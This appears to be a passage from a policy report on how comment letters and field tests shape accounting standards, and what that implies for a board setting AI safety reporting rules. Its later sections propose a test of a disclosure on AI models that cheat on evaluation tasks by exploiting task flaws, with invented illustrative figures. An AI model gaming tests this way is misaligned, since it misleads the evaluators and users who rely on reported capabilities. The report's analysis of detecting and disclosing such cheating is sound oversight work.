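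Cost, including staff time, was an important or very important reason for staying out for 61% of the investment firms, compared with only 18% of British preparers in an earlier survey. More than half of the investment firms (54%) said that others in their industry already represented their views. Only 14% had stayed out because they expected the IASB to adopt their position anyway, which is evidence against the idea that users are silent because they trust the board.

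Lack of expertise was a reason for 31% of the firms. Later research that Kabir reviews is divided on whether expertise is a barrier. In one study, the IASB's abstract debates discouraged investors, and two of its standard setters admitted that they sometimes talked past investors in meetings. In another, users argued from accounting concepts in their letters with no apparent difficulty. Both findings could be right, since users who lack the expertise mostly don't write letters.

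Sutton also expected people to lobby early, when a board is easier to influence, but the survey did not find this. Seven firms had taken part while the IASB was setting its agenda, compared with 20 during the comment period for an exposure draft. Some of the difference arose because the IASB had published 28 exposure drafts and only four discussion papers by then. But British preparers had behaved similarly towards their national board, although 22 of its 40 documents were discussion papers. Most people seem to wait until a board asks for comments. If an AI board doesn't openly invite comments in its early stages, the people who take part then will mostly be those paid to watch it.

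### An exception in sustainability reporting

Preparers do not always outnumber users. The ISSB published its first two exposure drafts on sustainability reporting in March 2022 and took comments until 29 July. Kulik and Dobler, in *Stakeholder participation in the ISSB's standard-setting process*, counted the respondents and measured the length of their letters. Preparers neither outnumbered users nor wrote longer letters, even when Kulik and Dobler counted only users of financial statements as users. When they also counted non-governmental, non-profit and inter-governmental organisations as users, users outnumbered preparers. Large companies did not outnumber small ones, but they wrote longer letters.

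This may be the closest parallel to AI safety reporting, because people want sustainability information for many purposes besides investment. But these were a new board's first drafts, and one of them was on climate, a subject with many well-staffed campaign groups. A new subject is not enough by itself to produce a balance among commenters. Earlier research on the International Integrated Reporting Council, which promoted reports that combine financial and other information, found that few of the commenters were users, as usual.

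The balance also depends on who counts as a user. Kulik and Dobler still describe investor participation as limited. An AI board that classed every campaign group as a user could report a good balance without hearing from any hospital or insurer that had used a safety report to make a decision.

### Do the letters change the standards?

*Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board* (Shields, Clacher and Zhang, 2019) is one of the largest tests of whether comment letters influence the IASB. It covers the board's rules on financial instruments, such as loans, bonds and derivatives. The researchers collected 5,078 answers from 1,695 letters to 70 questions, each of which asked whether people supported a particular proposal. Four researchers, three of them senior chartered accountants, judged that the IASB had dropped or changed 28 of the 70 proposals.

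The authors used a computer to score each answer for negative words from a standard list. They adjusted the list because words such as "loss" and "risk" are part of the subject, and they did not count phrases such as "no objections" as negative. They recorded separately whether the respondent said they agreed or disagreed.

The IASB was about ten percentage points less likely to drop a proposal when respondents said they agreed with it, but stated disagreement made no significant difference. Tone did make a difference. An answer one standard deviation more negative than average raised the predicted chance of the proposal being dropped from just over 40% to just under 45%. Respondents can object without saying that they disagree. The Australian Bankers' Association, for example, wrote that it appreciated the flexibility of a proposal, then warned that similar institutions would end up with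 accounts that readers could not compare.

Shields and colleagues suggest that people resist open attempts to push them, so a softer objection works better than a flat "no". A simpler explanation is that negative answers usually contain reasons, and reasons persuade. They controlled for the length of the answers, but length doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. The 5,078 answers also share only 70 outcomes, so the sample is smaller than it looks. When the IASB dropped a proposal, the study counts every objection to it as a success, including any that the board found worthless.

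Financial firms wrote about a third of the answers and had less success than other groups. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the IASB was about ten percentage points less likely to drop a proposal when a strongly negative answer came from a financial firm than when it came from another group. Regulators had more success than other groups both before and after the failure. The paper attributes the pattern to a shift in power from private to public bodies after the financial crisis. Banks may also have lost because they opposed what the board most wanted to do. In a survey cited in the paper, more than 76% of finance executives opposed a full move to fair value, and more than 92% expected the IASB to make it anyway. Once a board has settled on a direction, it may largely ignore objections to that direction while still listening carefully to complaints about details.

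Another result is more worrying for a body that developers would fund. On the contentious questions of how to classify and measure financial instruments, critics had more success if they gave money to the IASB's parent foundation, and also if someone from their country sat on the board. Donors are often large organisations with good technical staff, so the money may not be the reason. But a body with three donors would find it much harder than one with dozens to dispel the suspicion that donations buy influence.

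The number of letters may also matter. Procházka (2015), in *Lobbying on the IASB Standards*, counted the letters on IASB projects from 2006 to 2014. Exposure drafts that the board later stopped or revised and republished had received an average of 340 letters, compared with 107 for those it turned into standards. He concluded that the IASB tends to give in when lobbying is massive, which would conflict with its rule of weighing arguments instead of counting letters.

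His figures don't quite support that. Major projects drew about three times as many letters per draft as minor ones, and they are also more likely to contain mistakes that need a second draft. Two drafts account for much of the difference, one on revenue with 986 letters and one on leases with 760. The board revised both and eventually issued both as standards, so the critics got another chance to comment but did not stop either project. Procházka also counts revised and stopped drafts together, although the difference matters a lot to a company that wants to stop a rule.

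Older studies also conflict. Shields and colleagues review two American studies that concluded letters from companies had been instrumental in changing FASB's proposals, an Australian study that found final standards reflected the majority of letters, and others that found letters had little effect. Giner and Arce examined 539 letters on how companies should account for paying employees in shares. Most respondents opposed the IASB on three issues, and it changed its position on one of them.

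Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. If a board refuses a group's main demand but accepts twenty smaller ones, a researcher who counts every change will record a success, and one who looks only at the main demand won't. A group's influence also depends on the subject and the period, as the banks' experience after 2008 suggests. An average influence score for preparers would therefore be a poor guide to what one developer will achieve on a given draft.

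### Why a change after a letter may have another cause

Suppose a developer writes that a proposed disclosure would help people misuse its model, and the board removes the disclosure. The board may have read the letter and agreed. Its staff may also have found the problem themselves, a security agency may have raised it privately, or several members may have disliked the disclosure all along. The board might have removed the disclosure even if the developer hadn't written.

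Lobbyists also act strategically. Procházka notes that a company may give up on a less important standard to strengthen its position on a more important one. It could also ask for changes it already expects the board to make. The first tactic makes a company look less influential than it is and the second makes it look more influential, and a researcher who has only the letters cannot correct for either.

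A letter is better evidence of influence if it raised a new fact, the staff relied on that fact in a public paper, and a member changed position at the next meeting. Establishing this takes much longer than counting, but someone could do it for a single AI standard.

Board members also have views of their own. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied 149 FASB exposure drafts from 1973 to 2007 and the careers of the 39 people who served on the board in those years. They used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms to record whether the auditors thought a proposal would make accounts more or less relevant to decisions, and more or less reliable. Reliability here partly means how easily the accounts can be verified. Members who had worked in investment banking or investment management tended to propose standards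 that the auditors considered more relevant but less reliable, partly because these members favoured fair value. Much of the members' influence came before anyone could write a letter about the draft.

Allen and Ramanna warn that lobbying may affect who joins the board. The finance industry's growing power may have won its veterans more seats. The same could happen at an AI board. If most of its members came from developers, its drafts might suit developers from the start, and developers would have little reason to ask for changes. A researcher who counted successful requests would then conclude that developers had hardly any influence.

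Even technical comments can reflect the writer's interests. In *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014) examined the largest audit firms' letters to FASB from 1973 to 2006. They compared the firms' complaints that a proposal would make accounts less reliable with the ratings of two experienced research assistants who did not know the study's purpose. Relative to those ratings, the firms complained more when auditors faced more lawsuits and the SEC pursued more accounting cases, and as the number of large firms fell from eight to four. The researchers found no evidence that the firms lobbied for looser rules to please their clients, although they caution that their tests can't establish causes.

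Auditors can partly counterbalance preparers, because auditors who may end up in court want rules they can check compliance with. But information that is easy to check isn't always what readers need. An auditor of AI safety reports might prefer a count of the tests a developer ran to a judgment about whether they were the right tests. AI evaluators today often depend on developers for access, so a board can't assume that their letters would be as independent as auditors' letters.

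### What the letters leave out

During the financial crisis, EU leaders and finance ministers demanded that the IASB let banks reclassify some financial instruments, so that banks could retrospectively switch from reporting them at fair value to a method based on cost. The IASB agreed in 2008, outside its formal due process, as Shields and colleagues recount. A study of comment letters alone would miss this concession, which was one of the largest the board has made.

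Researchers can see some political pressure when a minister speaks in public, but Procházka points out that the companies behind the politicians usually stay hidden. Researchers also can't observe all the private meetings between lobbyists and standard setters, though surveys give a rough idea of how common these are. In Georgiou's sample of investment firms, 14% had met IASB members at pre-arranged private meetings, and 12% had an employee in one of the board's advisory or working groups. An earlier survey found that 25% of British preparers had held such meetings with members of the national board.

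The investment firms rated some of these methods above letters. Of those that gave an opinion, 56% thought having an employee in a working group was effective, compared with 52% for private meetings with members and 38% for letters. Only about 30 firms rated each method, so the gap between working groups and letters could be due to chance.

Letters are still a useful rough measure of who takes part, because firms that write them also tend to use other methods. Ten of the 14 investment firms that sent letters also worked through a trade association. But letters are a much worse measure of who has influence, since a company with good private access can leave its strongest arguments out of its letter.

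### Evidence from US government agencies

American agencies follow a similar procedure, called notice and comment, when they make regulations. They publish a proposal, take written comments and respond to the important ones in the final rule. Unlike an accounting board, an agency may have to defend its reasons in court.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 such rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

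This seems to contradict the finding that financial firms did worse at the IASB. Public attention may explain the difference. The agency rules drew only around 50 comments each, so few outsiders were watching, whereas banks were arguing about financial instruments during a crisis that many people blamed on them. If so, developers would have the most influence over routine technical amendments and the least over a rule that follows a well-known accident. The comparison is loose because researchers measured influence differently in the two studies.

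In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters counted the US Environmental Protection Agency's recorded contacts with outsiders before it published proposals for 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Industry averaged dozens of contacts per rule. Public interest groups, which averaged fewer than one, also commented on fewer than half of the published proposals.

Some of these contacts were unavoidable, since the agency needed information about factories that it could get only from their owners. An AI board would need information from developers for the same reason. But by the time an environmental group read a proposal, the agency and the industry had often discussed it for years, and a fair comment period could do little to make up for that.

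### Who answers US consultations on AI

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable, including through audits and disclosure. It received more than 1,440 comments. By its own count, about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations made up about 48% of the organisations, advocacy groups 37%, and academic and research bodies 15%.

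Industry therefore sent roughly 84 comments, about 6% of the total but nearly half of those from organisations. The second figure is a better guide to who supplied detailed proposals, although some individual commenters are experts too.

Far more comments came in 2025, when the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan and reported receiving more than 10,000. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent one. Together these made up about 0.03% of the total, though that share doesn't measure their influence. Both consultations asked about AI policy in general. A draft standard on how to report test results would probably attract far fewer individuals and a larger share of comments from industry. The European code of practice is closer to such a standard, though it still drew nearly 1,000 participants.

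### How far the accounting findings apply to AI

The research on cost is the most likely to apply to AI reporting rules. A hospital or an insurer has even less reason to comment on an AI safety standard than an investment firm has to comment on an accounting standard, because accounts are central to the firm's work. The pollution study probably applies too, since developers hold the information that a board needs to draft a standard.

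Preparers send the most letters to accounting boards, but they probably won't send the most to an AI board, because there are so few frontier developers. The difference between large and small preparers also won't matter much. Smaller companies often don't write to accounting boards, but every frontier developer has enough at stake that an AI board could expect a letter from each of them on every draft, while most users would never write.

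Researchers could not repeat the statistical tests of influence for an AI board either. Shields and colleagues had 70 decisions and 1,695 letters, whereas an AI board might make a dozen important decisions on its first standard and receive five letters from developers. An average of so few cases would mean little. Researchers would have to follow each decision through the staff papers, meetings and private contacts, which they can do only if the board keeps and publishes records of them.

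The IASB's concession in 2008 may be a better guide than the averages. The EU had made the IASB's standards compulsory for its listed companies and could have changed its own law, so the board had to take its demands seriously. Few companies that prepare accounts have such power on their own. A leading AI developer might have it over a voluntary standard-setting body, because a common standard would lose much of its value if that developer left. The developer could also make that threat privately, by phone.

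## Field testing a draft

Comment letters show a board what people expect to happen under a draft, while a field test lets the board watch people apply the draft to a real or realistic case. The difference matters most when everybody thinks a requirement is clear. For example, a developer and an evaluator could both write that they understand a definition of cheating, then count different runs as cheating when they apply it to the same records.

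A field test can show whether people understand a requirement as the board meant it and what it costs them to meet it. It can also show whether two preparers with the same facts produce comparable answers, and whether users can use those answers. The accounting tests with the most detailed published results dealt mainly with understanding and cost.

### What counts as fieldwork

The IFRS Foundation uses the wider term fieldwork. Its staff may interview preparers, auditors, regulators or users one at a time, bring several of them together in a workshop, or run experiments on how they interpret a proposal. The staff can:

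- ask participants to apply the proposal to actual transactions or contracts;
- give preparers or users case studies, for instance to check that draft guidance is clear and complete;
- study how users process information;
- assess how the proposal would affect companies' reporting systems and procedures;
- collect examples of current practice in an industry and consider how the proposal might change it.

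Some of these activities produce better evidence than others. An interview about likely changes to a computer system is close to a spoken comment letter, although the staff can ask follow-up questions. Only someone who has tried to apply the text can show the board where it fails. The Foundation doesn't rank the activities, so a board that has held a few interviews can say it has done fieldwork.

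The IASB expects to do some fieldwork on every project except minor or narrow amendments, and it weighs the cost against what it is likely to learn. If it does none, it must explain why to the trustees' oversight committee and on the project's web page, so people who expected a test can object while the board is still working.

### Twelve insurers and the word "similar"

The IASB tested its insurance standard, IFRS 17, in four rounds between 2009 and 2016. Sixteen insurers took part in the first round, 15 in the second, 30 in the third and 12 in the last. In the last round, the IASB wanted to learn whether insurers would interpret particular requirements consistently and what practical difficulties they would face, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Round IV topic-based field work*.

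The twelve testers included Allianz, AXA, China Life and Samsung Life. According to the IASB's *Methodology* (2016), the staff sent them a questionnaire with extracts from a near-final draft on 22 July 2016 and gave them until 23 September to answer. Board members and staff then met the testers to discuss their findings.

A rule on grouping contracts caused the worst trouble. An insurer sells some policies at a profit and others at a loss, and adding them all together can hide the losses. The draft therefore required insurers to group contracts that had, among other things, "similar expected profitability". The IASB's *Results* (2016) reports that testers interpreted "similar" differently, with some grouping contracts in profitability bands 2% wide and others using 5% bands. One tester said that moving from 2% to 5% would cut the number of groups for a single type of product from over a thousand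 to around fifty.

Letter writers could have told the board that "similar" was vague, but the trial showed that two defensible readings of the word could change one company's answer by a factor of twenty.

One tester reported the highest count, a million groups, by multiplying 10,000 product types by five profitability bands and 20 years of sales. The staff could not judge whether this was right because they did not know all the features of the contracts. A few testers regrouped their contracts several times and needed fewer groups on each attempt. Many had overlooked a provision about policyholders who share one another's returns or losses, and the few who applied it had far fewer groups. So part of the alarm about cost came from companies' first attempts at applying an unfamiliar rule.

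The board replaced the rule that November. Under the new text (IASB, 2016), an insurer had to separate contracts that would lose money from the start, then divide the rest into those with no significant risk of becoming loss-making and all the others. It could not group contracts issued more than a year apart. An insurer would therefore have at most three compulsory groups a year for each portfolio, or 60 over 20 years of sales. Ten of the 11 board members agreed to the change.

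The board also made it easier to switch to the standard. Most testers had said they could apply the new method in full to less than 10% of their existing contracts, usually because they lacked old data. The draft would have required such insurers to try a simplified version of the method before they could use an estimate of fair value. The board instead let them choose between the two.

The one-year limit restricts how far insurers can pool contracts, so they did not get everything they wanted. The board also kept its aim of exposing losses, which almost everyone who gave feedback supported. But the test let insurers influence the wording long after comments on the last exposure draft had closed in 2013. The staff published the questionnaire, and some outsiders answered it uninvited. However, the twelve testers were all insurers or financial groups that sell insurance, and the staff chose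 the extra reviewers from audit firms and national standard setters. This round could therefore show that a rule was workable, but not whether investors would learn anything from the figures.

### Fifty companies write mock disclosures

In its next large test, the IASB tried a new way of writing disclosure rules. Companies often treat the existing rules as a checklist, so their accounts can include irrelevant detail and still omit what readers need. In March 2021 the board proposed to describe what readers needed to know and let each company decide which information would meet that need. Most of the specific items in the rules would become optional examples. To test this approach, the board redrafted its disclosure requirements on fair value and on employee benefits such as pensions.

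Fifty companies tested one or both proposals. According to the IASB's *Preparer fieldwork* (2022), the staff asked each company to write the note it would publish under the proposal, complete a questionnaire and meet them to discuss the experience. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, ran a coordinated test with 22 preparers.

The IASB's *Preparer fieldwork results* (2022) reports that companies generally understood the objectives and that most supported having them. Companies met the objectives in very different ways. Some started with a blank page, and several of these restructured their notes substantially. Others matched their existing notes to the objectives and looked for gaps. Many of this second group said they might have produced something different without an existing note to start from.

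A few companies also disagreed with their auditors about whether a note met an objective. This is stronger evidence of a vague rule than a complaint in a letter, because both sides were judging the same note. Many companies feared that auditors and regulators would treat the optional items as compulsory. Almost all the banks and other financial institutions expected companies to become harder to compare.

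The board then compromised. According to the IASB's *Disclosure Initiative* (2023), it would keep stating objectives in future standards but would also require companies to disclose specific items. It dropped the changes to the two test standards, partly because the cost to preparers might exceed the benefit to users. The field test was one reason among several, since the board also had 111 comment letters and respondents to the draft had suggested a compromise. But the test gave the board actual notes to examine, and these supported the critics. The test's result is a warning for AI rules that name a topic and let each developer decide what to say about it, as California's law does.

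### Volunteers who estimate their own costs

Companies take part in these tests voluntarily. The IASB tried to include small companies in the 2021 fieldwork, but few came forward, and its staff admitted that large companies generally volunteer for the board's work. Some small companies said fair value and employee benefits hardly mattered to their accounts, or they outsourced the work. So most of the findings describe companies with large reporting departments. In the insurance test, an industry forum of finance chiefs nominated three of the twelve testers.

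In the 2021 exercise, 50 companies applied the draft, while board members and staff met 80 users, according to the IASB's *Cover paper* (2022). Some companies also showed their mock notes to people who used their accounts. But asking users for their opinion of a proposal does not test whether they can use the information. To test that, the staff could have given a group of analysts two companies' mock notes, asked which company had the riskier pension plan, and checked whether the analysts agreed.

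Preparers also supply the cost figures, which can be too high or too low without anyone being dishonest. A company that would have to pay for a rule has a reason to read it in the most expensive way, while a large volunteer with modern systems may underestimate what a small competitor would spend. Allianz told InsuranceERM (2016) that assessing every contract for profit or loss would be a huge amount of work, and that the level of detail affected its IT costs. Both statements are plausible, but neither includes a cost the board can check.

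In the 2021 test, some companies expected little extra cost, many expected costs that would fall after the first year, and some expected continuing costs. Some companies based their estimates on partial work because writing a complete note was too expensive. The staff reported the results in words instead of numbers, and by their definition "many" could mean either a small majority or a large minority. An AI board should publish the number of companies that gave each answer.

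### The OECD's pilot of an AI reporting form

The closest precedent in AI is a pilot by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policies. In 2023 the G7 countries produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. A G7 working group then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations followed the code. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) explains that it drafted a reporting form with help from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes, then asked a range of organisations for detailed feedback.

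The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) reports that twenty organisations from ten countries, including Canada, Israel, Japan and Switzerland, took part in the pilot between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The pilot aimed to refine the form and judge how well it worked.

The form came into use on 7 February 2025. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says the OECD published the first responses, from 19 companies, that April. The first round produced 25 reports in all, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD has since drawn on feedback and a pilot phase to prepare a second version, with which it hopes to attract a wider range of organisations.

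These submissions show that organisations could complete the form and that some were willing to do so without being legally required to. Participants also told the Japanese ministry that reporting had benefited them internally. That is an achievement for a voluntary scheme, but the benefits they described went to the organisations preparing the reports.

Neither the pilot nor the later reports could show whether the answers are comparable. Each organisation describes its own practices, so different answers may reflect different practices or only different readings of the question. The insurance test had the same problem because each insurer grouped its own contracts. The clearest result came from the one tester that applied two readings of "similar" to the same contracts.

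### A test with the same logs for everyone

A test of the specimen requirement on cheating runs can avoid that problem by giving every participant the same records. Under this requirement, a developer would report a model's time horizon in three ways: counting cheating runs as failures, counting them as successes if they passed, and leaving them out. No standard setter has proposed the following test, and its numbers are illustrative.

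An organiser with no stake in the outcome collects the logs of 600 runs by three models, known only as A, B and C. The runs are on tasks for which human completion times are already known. Each log contains the model's instructions, everything it did and its score. To measure how much cheating each team misses, the organiser also slips in 30 runs where it built a flaw into the task and confirmed that the model exploited it.

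Four developers and four independent evaluators then prepare the disclosure separately. Each team records its hours as it works, listing time spent searching for cheating separately from time spent on the calculation. It submits one set of figures after eight hours and another after 40, so the board can see how much a more careful search changes the result. If developers report far more hours than evaluators for the same work, the board can ask why.

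Suppose 40 of the runs are on long tasks and model A gets a passing score in 24 of them. One team decides that eight of those passes involved cheating, and another finds only two. Neither team finds cheating among the failed runs.

| How cheating runs count | Success rate if the team finds 8 | Success rate if the team finds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 16 of 40 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| As successes if they passed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
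| Left out | 16 of 32 (50%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |

The time horizon depends on a 50% success rate, so if cheating runs count as failures, the two teams would disagree about whether these tasks fall within the model's horizon.

Both teams get 60% when they count cheating runs that passed as successes, because a run's score does not depend on who looks for cheating. This makes the figure a useful control. If the teams' time horizons differ even under this rule, the teams are calculating them differently, and the board needs to specify a method. If the horizons match under this rule but not under the others, the teams differ in how they define cheating or how thoroughly they search for it.

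The organiser should also compare the teams' decisions run by run. The overall rate of agreement would be misleadingly high, because most runs are honest. If two teams each flag 20 runs out of 200 but only ten of these are the same, they agree on 180 runs, or 90%. But of the 30 runs that at least one team flagged, they agree on only ten, or a third. The second figure is a better measure of whether the definition works.

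A developer may recognise its own model from the logs despite the label. The organiser can compare the number of runs the developer flags with the number the other teams flag, and check whether the developer's count is relatively lower for its own model than for the other two. This would give the board direct evidence of whether developers apply the definition more leniently to their own models, which no comment letter could provide.

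Next, the organiser pays about 30 users, including regulators, insurers and hospital buyers, to rank the three models by how much unsupervised work they would trust each one with. Half see the three results, and the other half see a single figure that the preparer chose. The organiser should include one model that got much of its score by cheating. Users who understand the disclosure should then trust that model less than its highest figure suggests. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so two users guessing at random would agree one time in six.

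Different users should also see disclosures that different teams wrote about the same models. The users' rankings of the models should not depend on which team wrote the disclosure. A week later, the organiser can ask the users whether they remember all three results or only the largest.

The exercise would take about 410 hours of participants' time, at 40 hours for each of eight teams and three hours for each of 30 users. It could reveal large failures but not small differences, because the sample is small.

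### What would send the draft back

The board should publish its pass marks before the test starts, or it will be tempted to explain away an awkward result. It should return the draft to its staff if any of these things happens:

- Two teams' figures for the same model differ by more than the amount that users said beforehand would change their decisions.
- Two teams agree on fewer than two-thirds of the runs that either of them flagged.
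- Users rank the models differently depending on which team prepared the disclosure.
- Users who see three results rank the models no better than users who see one.

The two-thirds mark is a judgment call, and a board could reasonably set it higher. The first limit should come from users because they know what size of error would mislead them, whereas developers may prefer a generous tolerance because it is convenient for them.

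If the teams flag different runs, the staff should tighten the definition and add worked examples of borderline cases. If the teams agree but users misread the disclosure, the staff should change how it presents the results, or reconsider whether three results are better than one. High costs alone are not a reason to send the draft back, because the board has to weigh them against the benefits in its effects analysis.

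The staff should test the new wording with teams and logs that weren't part of the first test. The insurers who regrouped their contracts did better with practice, and AI teams would too. If the same people tested the second draft, they might agree because they were used to the exercise, and the board would wrongly credit the new wording.

### Who should hold the logs

Developers should not choose or keep the logs, because they could leave out runs that embarrass them. A custodian should run the models itself where it can, and otherwise draw runs at random from the developer's complete index. Developers could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each log when the run ends, so that anyone with the log could later check whether it was altered.

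Britain's AI Security Institute would have the technical skill to be the custodian, but it needs developers' goodwill to test their models, so a university or national statistics office might be more independent. Statistics offices already let approved researchers study confidential tax and health records in secure rooms, and evaluators could read logs the same way.

Most of the logs can be public, because the organiser can test models that anyone can download on ordinary software tasks that involve no dangerous knowledge. Outsiders could then repeat the whole test. However, the most capable models may cheat in subtler ways, so a definition that works on open models might fail on them.

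The custodian should therefore keep a second, smaller set of logs from the newest closed models. At least two independent evaluators and the company that made the model should see these logs, but rival developers should not. The board should pay the evaluators and give them the right to publish their conclusions. Before publication, the custodian should remove only dangerous or commercially sensitive details. If the developer and the evaluators disagree about whether a detail is too sensitive to publish, the custodian should decide and publish a general reason. The board should not rely on any claim about these logs that only the developer has checked.

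The results of the AI test need less secrecy than those of the insurance test. The insurers were testing the draft on their own contracts, so the IASB reasonably promised that only board members and staff would see a company's data without its permission. In the AI test, a developer's decisions about the shared open-model logs reveal nothing about its own systems. The board can therefore publish each team's name, figures and decision on every run. Hiding the names would hardly work with only four developers.

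A developer could still refuse to take part. The board should then run the test without it and publish the refusal. If that developer later writes that the definition is unworkable, the board can compare the developer's letter with the results from the eight or so teams that tried the definition.

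## Weighing the comments and deciding

When a comment period closes, the board has the letters, any survey answers and field results, and a draft that it can still change or abandon. The IFRS Foundation's boards must weigh responses by their analysis and evidence, rather than adopt a view because most respondents hold it. The staff may still count responses. They can sort respondents by type and region to find groups the board has not heard from and could ask for more views, and they can report how far respondents agree on a technical point.

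Investors can be under-represented in the comment letters. In December 2024 the IFRS Foundation trustees' oversight committee proposed changes to the *Due Process Handbook*, which contains the promise to seek investors out. According to the Foundation's staff paper *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026), the proposal drew 39 letters, of which about 36% came from the accounting profession and auditors and about 5% (two letters) from investors.

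When the staff seek out investors to fill that gap, they summarise what they hear, and the board considers the summary in public alongside the letters. The board also reports to the oversight committee, both during the project and at the end, on how it consulted investors. The weak point is that the board itself judges whether it has heard enough.

### A record of 200 letters

Suppose a board has published the specimen requirement, under which a developer reports three time horizons for a model, each using a different way of counting runs in which the model cheated. The board receives 200 comment letters. All the figures are invented.

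| Who wrote | Letters | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| People who sent one developer's form letter | 90 | 90 |
| Eight developers and bodies they fund | 40 | 36 |
| Evaluators and auditors | 30 | 9 |
| Academics and civil society groups | 25 | 2 |
| Public bodies, insurers and customers | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 138 |

Opponents sent 138 of the 200 letters (69%), but 90 of those were copies of a single text, sent as part of a campaign. Counting the campaign as one letter leaves 111 letters, 49 of them opposed (44%). Of those 49, 36 came from developers and bodies they fund, and these trace back to only seven companies, one of which ran the campaign. If each of the eight developers counts once, together with the bodies it funds and any campaign it ran, there are 78 respondents, 19 of them opposed (24%).

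All three percentages are correct. They differ in whether each letter, each text or each company is counted once, so whoever chooses the unit can determine the result.

The 24% figure should not decide the matter either, though a board that wants to go ahead will be tempted to quote it. The 78 respondents were self-selected, and an association of 500 hospitals counts the same as one graduate student. The board could also truthfully say that 88% of the companies that would have to comply are against the draft, since seven of the eight developers object. One of the nine opposing evaluators may have found a flaw that everyone else missed. If that evaluator's letter shows that nobody can apply the definition of cheating, the board has to fix the definition, even if the other 199 respondents were content with it.

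The staff must group letters in the same way when a campaign supports the draft. Suppose a safety group persuades 300 people to send a form letter in favour. The share of letters opposing the draft falls from 69% to 28% (138 of 500), although the board has learned nothing new. If the safety group is already one of the civil society respondents, the staff should count the form letters as part of its own letter, and the grouped figure stays at 19 of 78.

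The board should also group respondents that share a main funder. Suppose 12 of the civil society letters that don't oppose the draft come from groups that get most of their money from one foundation, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Counting the 12 groups as one respondent leaves 67 respondents, of whom 19 (28%) oppose the draft. A board that grouped developers' allies but not this foundation's grantees would deserve to be accused of bias.

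Grouping comments affects only the count. The staff still have to read everything, because a few of the 90 people who sent the form letter may have added a paragraph of their own. If one of them is a hospital technician who explains how she would misread the three results, her paragraph is evidence from a user. Software can find such additions in seconds.

### Reasons instead of percentages

The staff should turn the letters into a list of distinct reasons, with the evidence for each and the board's proposed answer. For the invented record, the list might look like this.

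| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence they offered | Board's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for cheating costs too much | The campaign and seven developers | One developer's time records: 60 hours to search and two to recalculate | Keep three results; let developers search a random sample of runs in very large tests |
| Readers will quote only the largest result | Five developers and an insurer | The insurer's account of a colleague who misread a similar report | Require an opening sentence that gives the full range, and test it on users |
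| Evaluators have to guess what a task's designers intended | Seven evaluators and one developer | Twelve runs on which one evaluator's own staff disagreed | Rewrite the definition and add worked examples |
| Describing the search helps people train models to evade it | Three developers and two evaluators | One evaluator's experiment with a published method | Publish a general description and give the details only to the regulator |
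| A careless search makes a model look more reliable | Six academics and four evaluators, all in favour of the draft | One evaluator found twice as much cheating when it searched for twice as long | Propose a minimum search |
| The rule will help foreign competitors | The campaign | None | Reject, because no letter explained how it would |

The number of letters behind each reason now matters much less. Ninety copies of the argument about foreign competitors get a short answer because they contain nothing to test, while one letter with twelve disputed runs leads to a new definition. The developers' complaint about cost succeeds in part because one of them sent records showing that the search is expensive but the two extra results are not. The board can therefore reduce the cost and keep the comparison. Supporters of the draft raised the point about careless searches, which a list of objections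 alone would have left out.

Writing this table gives the staff a good deal of power. They can merge two objections and answer the easier one, or describe a careful argument as a vague worry. A board can limit that power by publishing the table before debating it, listing each letter's number beside the reasons it gives, and allowing respondents two weeks to say that the staff have misread them. The work is manageable, since one person spending 20 minutes on each of the 111 distinct texts could read them all in a week.

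FASB's layout for small changes is worth borrowing. *Codification Improvements*, a FASB draft of many minor corrections, gives the reason for each amendment beside it instead of in a separate basis for conclusions, so readers don't have to match one document against another.

### Who paid for the letter and who met the board

The staff need to know who funds whom to group the 40 letters from developers and their allies, but public records of comments seldom show this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, lists each letter's author, organisation and date, but not funding. One entry for March 2024 in its *Comment Letters (Proposed Rule)* names a general counsel but no organisation.

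The US Supreme Court requires most outsiders who file a brief in somebody else's case to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and who paid for it. A board setting AI reporting rules could ask respondents the same questions, and also whether a developer gives them money, computing credits or early access to its models.

Such questions can make people suspect that the board will judge them by their funders. In 2013 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked people commenting on a proposed rule about silica dust to disclose who had funded the research they submitted. A group of senators objected that the agency might prejudge comments by their source and discourage people from writing. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer for access could worry about the same thing. The board should say beforehand that it will use the answers only to group letters in its counts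 and to decide which evidence needs an independent check. It should still accept a letter without a declaration, but mark the omission. Some respondents will lie, and company accounts and lists of grants will expose only a few of them. But the declaration takes only minutes, and without it the board cannot tell whether it has heard from 36 critics or seven.

Letters also leave out what people tell the board in person. In most rule-makings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, anyone who argues a case orally to officials must file a memo, normally within two business days, that names the people present and summarises the arguments. The FCC also bars most such contacts in roughly the last week before it votes, when opponents would have no time to reply.

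The memos can lack detail because the lobbyists write them. A developer may also be less frank about a weakness in its tests if it knows rivals will read the summary. An AI board should have its own staff write the log and publish each entry before the next public debate on the subject. Where a meeting covered dangerous details, the entry can give only the names, length and general topic. If the log shows 60 hours with developers and four with users, the board can see the imbalance in time to correct it, although a log does not itself equalise access.

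### Finding users and paying them

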